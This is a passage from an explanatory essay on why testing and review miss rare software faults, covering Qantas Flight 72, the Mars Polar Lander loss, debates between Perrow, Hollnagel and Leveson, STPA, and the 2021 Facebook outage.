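The computers' response to a spike depended on their state, particularly a timer. They filtered out almost all the spikes that unit 1 sent that day. The same unit had malfunctioned on a flight in September 2006, with false stall warnings for half an hour, but the crew reported no effect on the aircraft's path.

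The ATSB found that the unit had been attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another, but never learned what triggered the fault. It judged a software bug, electromagnetic interference and several other causes unlikely. It could not confirm or rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. The fault had appeared only three times in 128 million hours of operation of that model of unit.

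### Why review and testing missed it

Airbus created the flaw while fixing another one. The first version of the algorithm came from the smaller A320 and had no 1.2-second hold. During a test flight of an A340, the A330's sister model, in December 1991, both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the left-hand one, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the hold. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so it required the computers to take a new value before starting another hold. This requirement was a sensible precaution, but it also let the computers accept the spike.

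In their assessment, the safety engineers had foreseen the outcome, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, caused by a falsely high angle of attack. They rated it "hazardous", the second most serious category, and looked for ways it could happen. They found one, in which two air-data units sent wrong values at the same time, and calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. That figure may well be right, but it does not cover a single unit sending two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because nobody had thought of that.

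Airbus relied partly on the manufacturer's analysis to list the ways the air-data units might fail. That analysis did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew from experience that spikes occurred, but it had seen only a few on any one flight. It said it had considered spikes and other errors from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could cope with all of them. The tests covered the problem from the 1991 flight and checked that the redesign had broken nothing else. The ATSB thought the tests would not realistically have included two spikes at that spacing unless somebody already suspected a problem. Regulators would not normally have examined this kind of change.

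A stricter specification might not have helped. Engineers could have required the algorithm to withstand any failure of a single unit, but they already believed that it did. They would have required it to withstand repeated spikes only if they had already recognized that danger.

According to the ATSB, engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically working through the effects of every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially when it switched between modes. This would be a huge task for the whole flight-control system but a reasonable one for a small part that had just been redesigned. For example, a tester could simulate two spikes of a fixed size and vary how long each lasts, up to one second, and the delay between their starts, up to two seconds. Varying these times in steps of 40 milliseconds, the interval at which the computers sampled the data, would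 produce about 30,000 cases. A computer could easily run them all, but the tester would first have to think of simulating two spikes.

Within eight days of the accident, Airbus told crews how to switch off a faulty unit. On 27 December 2008 the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330. Its crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not suddenly drop. Airbus then replaced the algorithm with one that has no 1.2-second hold and stops using any unit whose values keep jumping. It also reviewed how the computers processed other measurements and found several other weaknesses, all minor.

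### The JetBlue incident of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was flying from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose also dropped without warning. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from a copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site.

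The A320's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) control its pitch and roll. According to preliminary information in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French investigation bureau BEA, the nose went down, probably while control was switching between ELACs, and the autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that JetBlue told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its technical staff had identified the second ELAC as the cause and that the airline had replaced it.

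Airbus came to suspect that the problem went beyond one faulty box, and its preliminary assessment identified the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November it alerted airlines worldwide to the action required, which European and American regulators made compulsory the same day. Airbus said publicly that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The NTSB's account, public by January 2026, is more cautious, calling the software design only a "possible contributing factor" and describing the investigation as still under way.

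If these early findings hold up, both cases involved corrupted data that the software failed to contain. In both, the trouble came during a switch, on the A330 from a held value to a fresh one and on the A320 from one computer to another. In 2011 the ATSB warned about errors at such transitions and about particles striking chips, for which there were then no specific certification requirements. But the cause of the JetBlue incident is not settled, and a software flaw that Airbus found afterwards may not explain it.

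### Why two passed tests say nothing certain about the inputs between them

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He explained his reasons in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. One reason was that engineers cannot test software the way they test most other products, because software is not continuous.

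In a continuous system, a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. If engineers also know how steeply the output can change, a few tests can cover a whole range of inputs. Suppose a mechanical linkage moves an elevator by at most two degrees for each degree the pilot moves a lever. If an engineer finds that the elevator is in the right place with the lever at 2 degrees and at 4 degrees, she knows without another test that at 3 degrees it will be within two degrees of both those positions.

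Software generally offers no such limit, because a program can do one thing when a number is below some value and something entirely different when it is above. Suppose a tester sends the A330's algorithm one short spike and then another, lasting 0.4 seconds, that starts 0.7 seconds after the first. The computers ignore the second spike because it is over before the hold ends. If she starts the second spike 1.3 seconds after the first instead, the hold has already ended, so the spike starts a new hold and the computers ignore it again. Both tests pass, but a delay of 1.2 seconds, which is between the two, makes the nose drop.

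Engineers can sometimes make software behave more like a continuous system. The A330's software did this by limiting how fast the average could change, which kept a sudden jump in the data from causing a sudden jump in the aircraft's controls. The flaw was that the limit did not apply to one sample.

### How many hours without a failure are enough

Engineers might give up on certainty and use tests to estimate how often a system fails. Suppose failures occur randomly at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and test conditions match real use. The chance of seeing no failure in T hours is then e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is ln 20, or almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/T, a test of T hours would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. An engineer who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/T.

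After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, engineers can claim only that the failure rate is no more than about three per thousand hours. For failures that could destroy an aircraft, the European guidance that applied to the A330 set a limit of one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand copies running day and night, it would still take 342 years. If a failure occurs and the engineers change the software to fix it, they have to start counting again, unless they can show that the change introduced no new fault. The same arithmetic limits what tests without a failure can show about a language model's rare behaviours.

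Two papers from 1993 examined possible ways round this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered several, including statistical models that use the falling rate at which testers find bugs to predict how often the finished program will fail. They found that these models also need impossibly long tests to support claims about such low failure rates.

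In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how confident someone should be in a system after watching it run for some time without failing, if she started with no opinion about its failure rate. Under their assumptions, she should give it only about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. To have even that much confidence in a billion hours without failure, she would need to have already seen a billion. She could be more confident if she had good reasons to trust the system before the test, but then most of her confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the test.

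### What certification adds to testing

Regulators accept that tests cannot support such claims. In its 1988 guidance on aircraft systems, the FAA stated that it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development and testing. The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, and engineers calculate the probability of those failures mainly from the failure rates of hardware. For software, regulators look at how carefully the manufacturer developed it, and they expect the rest of the system to limit the effects of the errors that remain.

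The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178, which sets more demanding levels of rigour for software whose failure would have worse consequences. The 1985 version, which applied to the A330, had three levels. The 1992 version had five, and another revision, DO-178C, followed in 2011. Airbus developed the A330's flight-control software to the highest level. It wrote the requirements in a formal graphical language, which allowed tools to generate much of the code automatically. Such methods make the code less likely to depart from the requirements, and a formal proof can rule this out. But if the requirements are wrong, code that meets them will be wrong too. The ATSB notes that experts widely agree that when software contributes to an accident, the fault is usually in the requirements and not in the code. There is also no sound way to convert a level of rigour into a number of failures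 per hour.

Even the 1985 standard warned that a disciplined process might not be enough for aircraft whose computers have full authority over the controls, and that designers might also need measures such as redundancy. Redundancy works well against random hardware faults. If each of two units fails in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But design faults are not independent when the units run the same program. On Flight 72, the first nose-down command came from one primary computer, which then detected a fault in its own commands and handed over to others. The next pair of spikes that could trigger the error produced it again in a different primary computer.

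Manufacturers can have separate teams write different programs for the same task, hoping that the teams will not make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can assume the mistakes will be different. In experiments, separately written programs had sometimes failed on the same inputs, and showing by testing that this almost never happens would again take far too long.

The A330's fault-tolerant design limited the harm from a flaw its designers did not know about. After the second drop, the computers had detected enough faults to switch to the mode without stall protection, so there was little chance of many more drops as severe as the first. Near the ground, the stall protection acts only if the high angle lasts for two seconds, and the computers reject any unit whose value is wrong for more than one second. The ATSB concluded that the flaw was very unlikely ever to have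 caused the loss of an aircraft. This is probably the best argument for safeguards that do not depend on knowing what will go wrong.

Real flights produce inputs that no engineer thought of, so an aircraft's service record can teach engineers things that careful development and redundancy cannot. But they learn from an odd event only if somebody investigates it. After the half-hour of false warnings in 2006, maintenance staff tested the unit, found nothing wrong and put it back into service. The ATSB considered this reasonable, since faults in one of several redundant units are common and this fault had not affected the flight controls.

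The 3/T rule also applies to service records. By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown 28 million hours with one such accident. The ATSB calculated a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours and concluded that this met the certification limit for a hazardous failure, one per ten million hours. That is a fair best estimate, but a single event is very little evidence. With one failure in T hours, the 95% upper limit is about 4.7/T, which here is one failure per six million hours, so the record cannot rule out a true rate above the certification limit. Even with no accidents, 28 million hours would have been slightly too few to show that the rate met the limit.

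Airbus had set itself a stricter target of less than one such failure in a billion hours. If the aircraft had met it, the chance of even one such accident in 28 million hours would have been under 3%. The safety assessment had shown that the design met the target, but only for the one cause it had identified.

The industry's overall record is more reassuring. Airbus points out that modern aircraft with complex flight-control systems, such as the A320 and A330, have a lower accident rate than earlier generations, and the ATSB found no strong evidence that such systems had generally fallen short of appropriate safety levels. A regulator can reasonably take this as a sign that the methods work. It is weaker evidence about a particular new program that has not yet been used on passenger flights.

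## The Mars Polar Lander and the dispute over predicting emergent behaviour

Unlike the investigators of Flight 72, who had an intact aircraft and its recordings, engineers had no data from the descent of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared on 3 December 1999. To save money, the project had decided that the lander would not send data on its way down. At 12:02 p.m. Pacific time the spacecraft turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth and cut off the signal, as planned. It should have landed 12 minutes later and begun transmitting 24 minutes after that, but nobody heard from it again.

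The review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, found a probable cause for the loss, although it had not expected to. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the software had probably switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground because of a false signal from the legs about a minute earlier. The board considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and judged seven of them plausible, including a steep landing site and a heat shield damaged by a small meteoroid. It had "little doubt" that the engines had stopped early, but it could not rule out the others without flight data.

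### How the legs could have switched off the engines

The lander was to swing out its three legs at about 1,500 metres, while still hanging from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg would send a signal when that leg touched the ground. The software then had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over.

The sensors also tended to send a brief false signal when the legs sprang open. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and registered a touchdown only after two positive readings in a row. A false signal had to last at least 10 milliseconds to cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths, the result depended on when the signal started. A 16-millisecond signal that starts at a random moment covers two readings 60% of the time.

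After two such readings, the software stored a touchdown for that leg and never cleared it. The engines would then have stopped as follows:

1. The legs open 4 minutes 13 seconds after the lander enters the atmosphere. The jolt sets off a sensor for long enough to cover two readings, and the software stores a touchdown.
2. The jolt dies away and the sensor correctly reports no contact, but the stored touchdown remains.
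3. About a minute later, the radar detects that the lander is 40 metres up. The software checks for sensors that are stuck on. This sensor is now quiet, so it passes.
4. The software may now act on a touchdown. It has one in storage, from a sensor that it has just marked as healthy, so it stops the engines.

At that point the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Without thrust, it would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later at 22 metres per second, about nine times the intended speed. Engineers fixed the fault in the next lander, planned for 2001, with one line of code that clears the stored value before each new check.

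To measure how long the false signals lasted, engineers twice opened the legs of the 2001 lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted between 7.3 and 26.5 milliseconds, and both times at least one leg produced a signal long enough to stop the engines. The board considered it almost certain that at least one leg had done the same on Mars, assuming the lander was still working when its legs opened.

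### Why reviews and tests missed the fault

Some of the engineers knew about the false signals. The spacecraft's requirements included a rule that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). Engineers wrote the rule to keep out false signals but did not record that reason. When engineers turned the requirements into a software specification, they copied the neighbouring sentences but left out the rule. Because it was missing from the specification, nobody tested for it.

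The software also had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant. Sudden changes in workload had caused problems on other missions. The precaution was sensible, but it helped to create the fault, as the 1.2-second hold had on the A330.

According to JPL, engineers had several chances to find the problem. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed signs of the false signal, but engineers did not recognise their importance. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code line by line without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who probably knew about the signal. Testers also simulated a sensor that was stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence. As on Flight 72, the software could handle an error that persisted but not one that came and went.

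The best chance to find the fault came on 4 June 1998, when technicians opened the legs of the actual spacecraft with the touchdown software running. The sensors had been wired wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing, so no signal reached the software. When the technicians pushed up on the feet, the software detected no touchdown, and they traced the problem to the wiring and corrected it. They pushed on the feet again and the software detected a touchdown, but they did not repeat the leg-opening test. The board thought that repeating it might have revealed the fault.

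Experts identified the danger before the landing. The lander's sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost in September 1999. Lockheed Martin, which built both spacecraft, had supplied navigation data in English units instead of metric ones, according to the *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*. JPL then asked more than 50 senior specialists to look for ways the lander might fail. Their *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a loss back to its possible causes, included a premature signal from a touchdown sensor. The specialists had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

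Engineers eventually found the fault by accident during a test on the 2001 lander. One of them pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, realised his mistake and let go. He was surprised when the engines later shut down prematurely.

### Why testing the parts in pairs was not enough

The lander's loss resembles the failures Rushby describes, in which engineers check parts in pairs and a third part then interferes with one of the pairs. In his notation, A‖B ⊢ P (A and B together have property P) and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C lacks P.

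On the lander, A is the leg sensors, B is the touchdown software and C is the mechanism that swings out the legs. P is the property that the engines stop when a foot touches the ground and not before. Engineers got evidence for P by pushing on the feet and by simulating a stuck sensor. Leg tests gave them evidence for Q, the property that the legs open properly and the sensors still work afterwards. But with all three parts connected, the mechanism could open the legs as intended and still jolt a sensor into sending a signal that the software stored, so P failed.

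The lander does not fit the scheme perfectly. Engineers had tested P in a few cases but had not proved it. Whether the software worked correctly also depends on which document is used to check it. The software arguably met its own specification, but it broke the rule about sensor data in the requirements for the whole spacecraft.

People on the project had the knowledge needed to predict the failure, although Rushby attributes such failures to ignorance. The people who tested the legs had data showing the false signal, the systems engineers had written a rule that would have excluded it, and the programmers knew that the software did not clear a stored touchdown signal. Nobody combined these facts. Anyone who knew all three could have worked out the result on paper, so the failure was not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

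Checking every combination of parts in advance quickly becomes impractical, since a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. But engineers can check a small piece of the design completely, and Rushby recommends doing this with automated tools and very simplified models. The touchdown logic stores four yes-or-no values for each leg and two for the whole lander, which makes 2^14, or 16,384, combinations. A computer could check all of them almost instantly to see whether the engines can ever stop without a touchdown signal that arrived below 40 metres. But the engineers would have to think of checking for this, and they had left essentially the same requirement out of the specification.

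### Perrow's normal accidents

Some researchers think failures like this will keep happening however careful engineers are. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve there had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling.

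Perrow argued that two features of a system together make such accidents inevitable. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. In a complex but loosely coupled organisation, such as a university, strange things happen all the time, but people usually have time to sort them out. A tightly coupled assembly line can stop suddenly, but the reason is usually easy to see. When a system has both features, small problems can combine in ways nobody understands until it is too late. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

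He also argued that the usual remedies can make matters worse. An extra safety device adds parts that can interact with the others. Organisational remedies conflict, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and immediate obedience to a plan. Perrow concluded that the risks of nuclear power and nuclear weapons outweighed the benefits and that society should abandon both.

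The lander was certainly tightly coupled. The software had to act within 50 milliseconds, and a radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so no controller could have intervened during a two-second fall. The case also supports Perrow's point about safety devices. The two-reading rule, the check for stuck sensors and the steady processor workload were all precautions, and the fault came from how they worked together.

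It is harder to argue that the loss was inevitable, because the chain of events was short and repeating one test might have exposed the fault. Perrow could reply that his claim concerns complex systems in general, and that if engineers had caught this fault, some other unexpected interaction would eventually have destroyed a spacecraft. The board did find other weaknesses that could have ended the mission. But that broader claim is very hard to test, because a long period without accidents does not count against it.

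Rushby considers his diagnosis very similar to Perrow's and also recommends reducing complexity and tight coupling, but through design. The reviewers who wrote the board's report, for example, thought in hindsight that the software should not have read the touchdown sensors until the lander was 40 metres up. By then the false signals would have ended, so the software would have had none to store.

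### Organisations that rarely have accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. They observed air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. These systems are complex and tightly coupled, yet they had remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers called them *high-reliability organisations*.

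They attributed the good records largely to the way people worked. Crews trained constantly, watched each other's tasks and reported their own mistakes without being punished. Orders came from the top in routine work, but in an emergency the person who knew most about the problem could take charge, and on a carrier even a junior sailor could halt a landing. This arrangement was an answer to Perrow's claim that an organisation cannot be centralised and decentralised at once.

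The lander project worked very differently. It had to reach Mars for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier lander that was itself cheap. Many of the developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one person, with no colleague to check the work. The board concluded that communication between groups had broken down and that people had too little time to think about the unintended consequences of their decisions. A high-reliability theorist would not be surprised that the leg test and the code review took place two weeks apart without the right people talking to each other.

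A carrier crew, however, can learn from thousands of landings, while the Mars Polar Lander would land only once, so its designers needed to find the fault on the ground. The theory does suggest how they might have found it, since the test with the wrong wiring was a sort of near miss and a more cautious organisation would have repeated it.

A good safety record cannot easily settle the argument with Perrow, since he expects accidents to be rare. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan instead looked for close calls in the history of US nuclear weapons, whose safety record looked excellent. He found so many that he thought Perrow's theory explained them better than high-reliability theory did. But close calls are ambiguous too, because a high-reliability theorist can point out that something or someone prevented the disaster each time.

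Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the theory for a different reason. She argues in *Safety-III*, a recent paper on healthcare and other complex systems, that it confuses reliability with safety. A gun that always fires is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping centre, but it is safe only in the desert. The lander's software was reliable in this sense because it would have stopped the engines every time it had stored a touchdown signal from a healthy sensor. Leveson adds that organisations that followed high-reliability principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, citing the explosions at the Texas City refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. These two disasters make it doubtful that following the principles is enough, though they cannot show that the principles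 do harm.

### Hollnagel and the case for adaptation

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel is a founder of *resilience engineering*, which studies how people and organisations keep a system working when conditions change. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he criticises what he calls *Safety-I*, the aim of having as few things as possible go wrong. He thinks it leads people to explain accidents by looking for the part or person that failed. He proposes *Safety-II*, the aim of having as many things as possible go right.

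Hollnagel argues that instructions never cover every situation, so nurses, pilots and technicians constantly adjust what they do, and this is usually why things go well. But many people adjust at once, and occasionally their small, reasonable adjustments combine to produce a large and harmful result. Someone who looks for a broken part after such an accident will not find one. Hollnagel calls these outcomes emergent and argues that *linear causality*, in which one event causes the next, cannot explain them. Since nobody can list all the combinations in advance, he wants organisations to study everyday work and help people adapt.

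Hollnagel's approach has little to offer a lander during its last two seconds, when no person could adapt anything, but it is more useful in the years before landing. In the 1997 leg test, the legs opened as they should and nothing broke. An engineer looking only for failures had no reason to study the result, but one who wanted to know exactly what happens when legs open normally might have asked where the extra signal went. The engineer who pressed the button too early also found the fault through the kind of variation in human behaviour that Hollnagel values, although nobody would plan to find faults this way.

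The lander's loss is emergent only in the wider sense that it came from the interaction of the parts. It is not emergent in Hollnagel's sense, because a simple chain of events explains it: the legs opened, a sensor sent a signal, the software stored it, the lander reached 40 metres and the engines stopped.

### Leveson's reply

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) rejects nearly all of this, often angrily. She writes that in 40 years of work she has never met an engineer who believed that people can foresee everything, and that the Safety-I that Hollnagel attacks barely exists. Engineers have tried to prevent accidents before they happen for at least a century.

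Her main disagreement with him is about emergence. She agrees that safety is an emergent property, since it depends on how the parts of a system interact, but she denies that this makes it unpredictable or impossible to explain. Her example is gridlock. Nobody can predict it by studying cars one at a time, because it depends on the number of lanes, the time of day and whether drivers have changed their travel times because of earlier jams. These influences form loops, so a simple chain of causes does not describe them. Yet she can explain why the I-5 motorway in Seattle jams every weekday at rush hour, and a traffic engineer with suitable tools can analyse and predict it. She thinks the same is true of accidents in critical engineered systems, which people "usually can predict and prevent" if they use modern methods.

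She is right that nonlinear systems can be predictable, but some of her evidence is about explaining accidents rather than predicting them. She writes that she has never found an accident that nobody could explain, except for a few that nobody investigated properly or that involved physics scientists did not yet understand. Hollnagel does not really deny this. In a passage she quotes, he accepts that people can explain an emergent outcome, though with "a different kind of explanation". But explaining an accident afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted it. The gridlock example is better evidence, but people can learn from thousands of past rush hours in Seattle, whereas this lander had never landed before.

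Leveson sees accidents as the result of inadequate control. Control includes everything that keeps a system within safe limits, such as software, procedures, managers and regulators. Her paper on healthcare describes a patient who did not receive a drug before an operation. The surgical procedure was new to the hospital, similar operations had not needed the drug, and nobody had told the nurse about the change. The electronic record did not specify who should give the drug, and everyone involved thought somebody else was doing so. A conventional investigation might still have blamed the nurse. The hospital could prevent a repeat by assigning the task to someone and adding a check, without predicting what any particular nurse would do.

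She also thinks that Hollnagel puts too much of the burden on front-line workers. They can rescue a system only if its designers have given them a way to notice that something is wrong, accurate information in time to act on it, and the means to act. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded basement electrical equipment that they needed. Studying what usually goes well can also be misleading, because a practice may succeed a hundred times and fail when conditions change.

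Leveson now concedes that designing for events nobody has foreseen "may not be possible in all cases". She writes that resilience will always have limits, though better analysis can extend them.

### Leveson's method applied to the lander

Leveson's method for finding hazards is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In older methods such as *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers consider how each part of a system might fail and work out the consequences. This suits systems in which accidents start with a broken part, but the lander could have been lost without anything breaking. In STPA, engineers start with the losses that people want to prevent and identify which commands could lead to them. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and her colleague John Thomas, describes the method's four steps.

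The analyst first defines the losses and hazards. Here the loss is the mission. One hazard is that the lander is above the ground without enough thrust to land safely, and another is that its engines are still firing after touchdown. She then uses these hazards to derive limits on the engines' behaviour. They must not stop before touchdown, and they must stop within 50 milliseconds after it.

Next she draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The software sends commands to the engines, and the leg sensors and radar send information back. The diagram can also include people. For example, systems engineers send requirements to programmers, and testers should send results back to both.

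In the third step, she takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to stop the engines, the results would look like this:

| Way the command could be unsafe | Result on the lander |
| --- | --- |
| It does not come when needed | The engines keep firing on the ground and may tip the lander over |
| It comes when it should not | The engines stop in the air and the lander falls |
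| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A delay of more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown may tip the lander over |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, since the engines stop once and for all |

In the last step, the analyst asks why the software might send an unsafe command. It would stop the engines in the air if its stored information wrongly indicated a touchdown. This could happen if a sensor was stuck, the wiring was faulty, a sensor sent a brief false signal, or the stored information was out of date. To learn whether a brief false signal is realistic, she would have to ask the sensor engineer when a sensor can report contact without touching anything. He could have told her that this can happen when the legs open. She would then write a requirement that the software must discard any touchdown recorded above 40 metres, and a tester would check it.

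This is less convincing than it looks, because it is easy to find a fault when one already knows where it is. JPL's specialists had reached the second row of the table with an ordinary fault tree, but then went wrong by accepting a description of the software. An STPA analyst could have made the same mistake. STPA's advantage is that it prompts more detailed questions about stored information and communication between teams, both of which mattered here. The project's own engineers had analysed the system upwards from its parts, but they never made a formal fault tree for the whole system. The board recommended that future projects make one, which suggests that a fault tree might have been enough if someone had used it early and checked the answers against the code.

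### How well STPA works

A few researchers have directly compared STPA with older methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a system that prevents aircraft collisions. The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

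Sulaman, Beer and colleagues reached a result less favourable to STPA in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019). They applied both methods to a car's system for avoiding collisions with vehicles ahead and got similar results. So STPA may do better when some analysts use it or on some systems, but neither study suggests that older methods miss most of the problems that matter.

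Both studies have limits. Students are not experienced safety engineers, and one car system is a small sample. More importantly, the researchers compared only what people found in paper analyses. Without a complete list, they could not tell how many hazards every method had missed. A longer list of requirements might also include many that would never prevent an accident.

Leveson's broader evidence is the low accident rate of modern aviation, which she credits to system safety engineering, the tradition that STPA extends. Most of that record comes from before STPA was in wide use, and aviation also benefited from better engines, radar and pilot training. For healthcare, she cites a long list of early applications and calls the approach "promising and proven". The applications support "promising" better than "proven", since being able to apply a method in a hospital does not show that fewer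 patients come to harm.

### What the two sides mean by "predict"

Much of the dispute arises because people use "predict" to mean different things. When Leveson writes that people can predict emergent outcomes, she mostly means that an analyst can identify a dangerous kind of event and the ways it might happen, so that designers can block them. Hollnagel doubts that anyone can list every combination of ordinary events that might cause harm. They can both be right, just as a traffic engineer can know that the motorway will jam at half past five without knowing which driver will brake first. Perrow also makes predictions, but they concern whole classes of technology, and he does not claim to know which accident will come next.

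Leveson's meaning is close to what engineers need for a guarantee. If the lander's software had used only touchdown signals that arrived below 40 metres, no false signal from the opening legs could have stopped the engines, however long it lasted and whichever leg it came from. The designers would not have needed to predict those details. But such a guarantee covers only dangers that somebody has identified, and no method can certify that its list of dangers is complete.

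Leveson and Perrow also disagree about the facts. Leveson thinks analysts who start from hazards can find most of the important dangers without going through every combination of parts. Perrow thinks that in the most complex systems they will always miss some, and that each new safeguard may add another danger. He would abandon some of these systems that she would try to control. Hollnagel and Leveson disagree about whether an organisation with limited money should spend it on studying and supporting everyday work or on redesigning the system. She accepts, however, that people must be able to adapt, and he does not want engineers to stop preventing known hazards.

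Researchers could test some of these claims by comparing the hazard analyses that engineers wrote before a system entered service with the accidents that followed, but this would take many systems and many years. The fault tree from JPL's specialists is a single such case, and both sides could cite it. The specialists identified the most probable cause of the loss beforehand, as Leveson would expect, but they did not discover that the software would allow that failure.

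## The Facebook outage of 2021 and the Amazon Web Services outage of 2025

The Mars Polar Lander was one machine with one chance to land. Facebook and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, each run on a huge number of computers that constantly affect one another and that engineers change every day. Both companies keep detailed records and employ specialists in preventing failures, but Facebook disappeared from the internet for about six hours on 4 October 2021. In October 2025, AWS engineers repaired a faulty address record in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen.

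### How Facebook disconnected itself

Facebook keeps its data in large data centres. Smaller facilities around the world receive users' requests and pass them on over a private fibre-optic network called the backbone. Facebook (2021) explained the outage a day later in *More details about the October 4 outage*. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to check the backbone's available capacity, but the command accidentally disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a company spokesman said there was nothing to add.

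Users find Facebook through the *domain name system* (DNS), which turns names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. A company's *name servers* hold the official addresses. Internet providers and other companies run *resolvers*, which request addresses from the name servers and keep copies for a while. A resolver can reach a name server only if it has a route there. A network sends neighbouring networks *route announcements*, which list the addresses it can deliver data to, and it can later withdraw an announcement.

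Facebook's name servers are in the smaller facilities, and they withdraw their own routes if they lose contact with the data centres. This makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, because resolvers then use the name servers elsewhere. But on 4 October every facility lost contact at once, so all the name servers withdrew their routes and nobody could reach them, even though they were still running. According to the university course notes *Facebook Outage of 2021*, resolvers kept their copies of Facebook's address for only 300 seconds, so those copies soon expired.

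*Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020), a report on British infrastructure, calls this pattern "unwanted synchronisation". Parts that normally behave independently start to act together because something affects all of them. An engineer who tested one name server would have seen it behave correctly.

Facebook's account gives no times, but Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, recorded the outage from outside. The times below are in UTC and come from Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*.

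| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 15:40 | Facebook's network makes an unusual number of route changes |
| About 15:50 | Cloudflare's resolver can no longer find facebook.com |
| 15:58 | Cloudflare notices that Facebook has stopped announcing the routes to its name servers |
| About 21:00 | Facebook starts announcing routes again |
| 21:20 | Cloudflare's resolver can find facebook.com again |

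Facebook's services came back later than its address did. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, by the Meta engineer Richard (2022), gives the length of the outage as about six hours, while *Facebook Outage Analysis*, by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, gives it as more than seven.

The withdrawn routes probably did not cause most of the harm to users, since the data centres were cut off anyway. But they did add to the load on DNS resolvers around the world, which received about 30 times as many queries as usual because apps and people kept trying to reach Facebook. Cloudflare's resolver handled the increase.

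### Why engineers took so long to get back in

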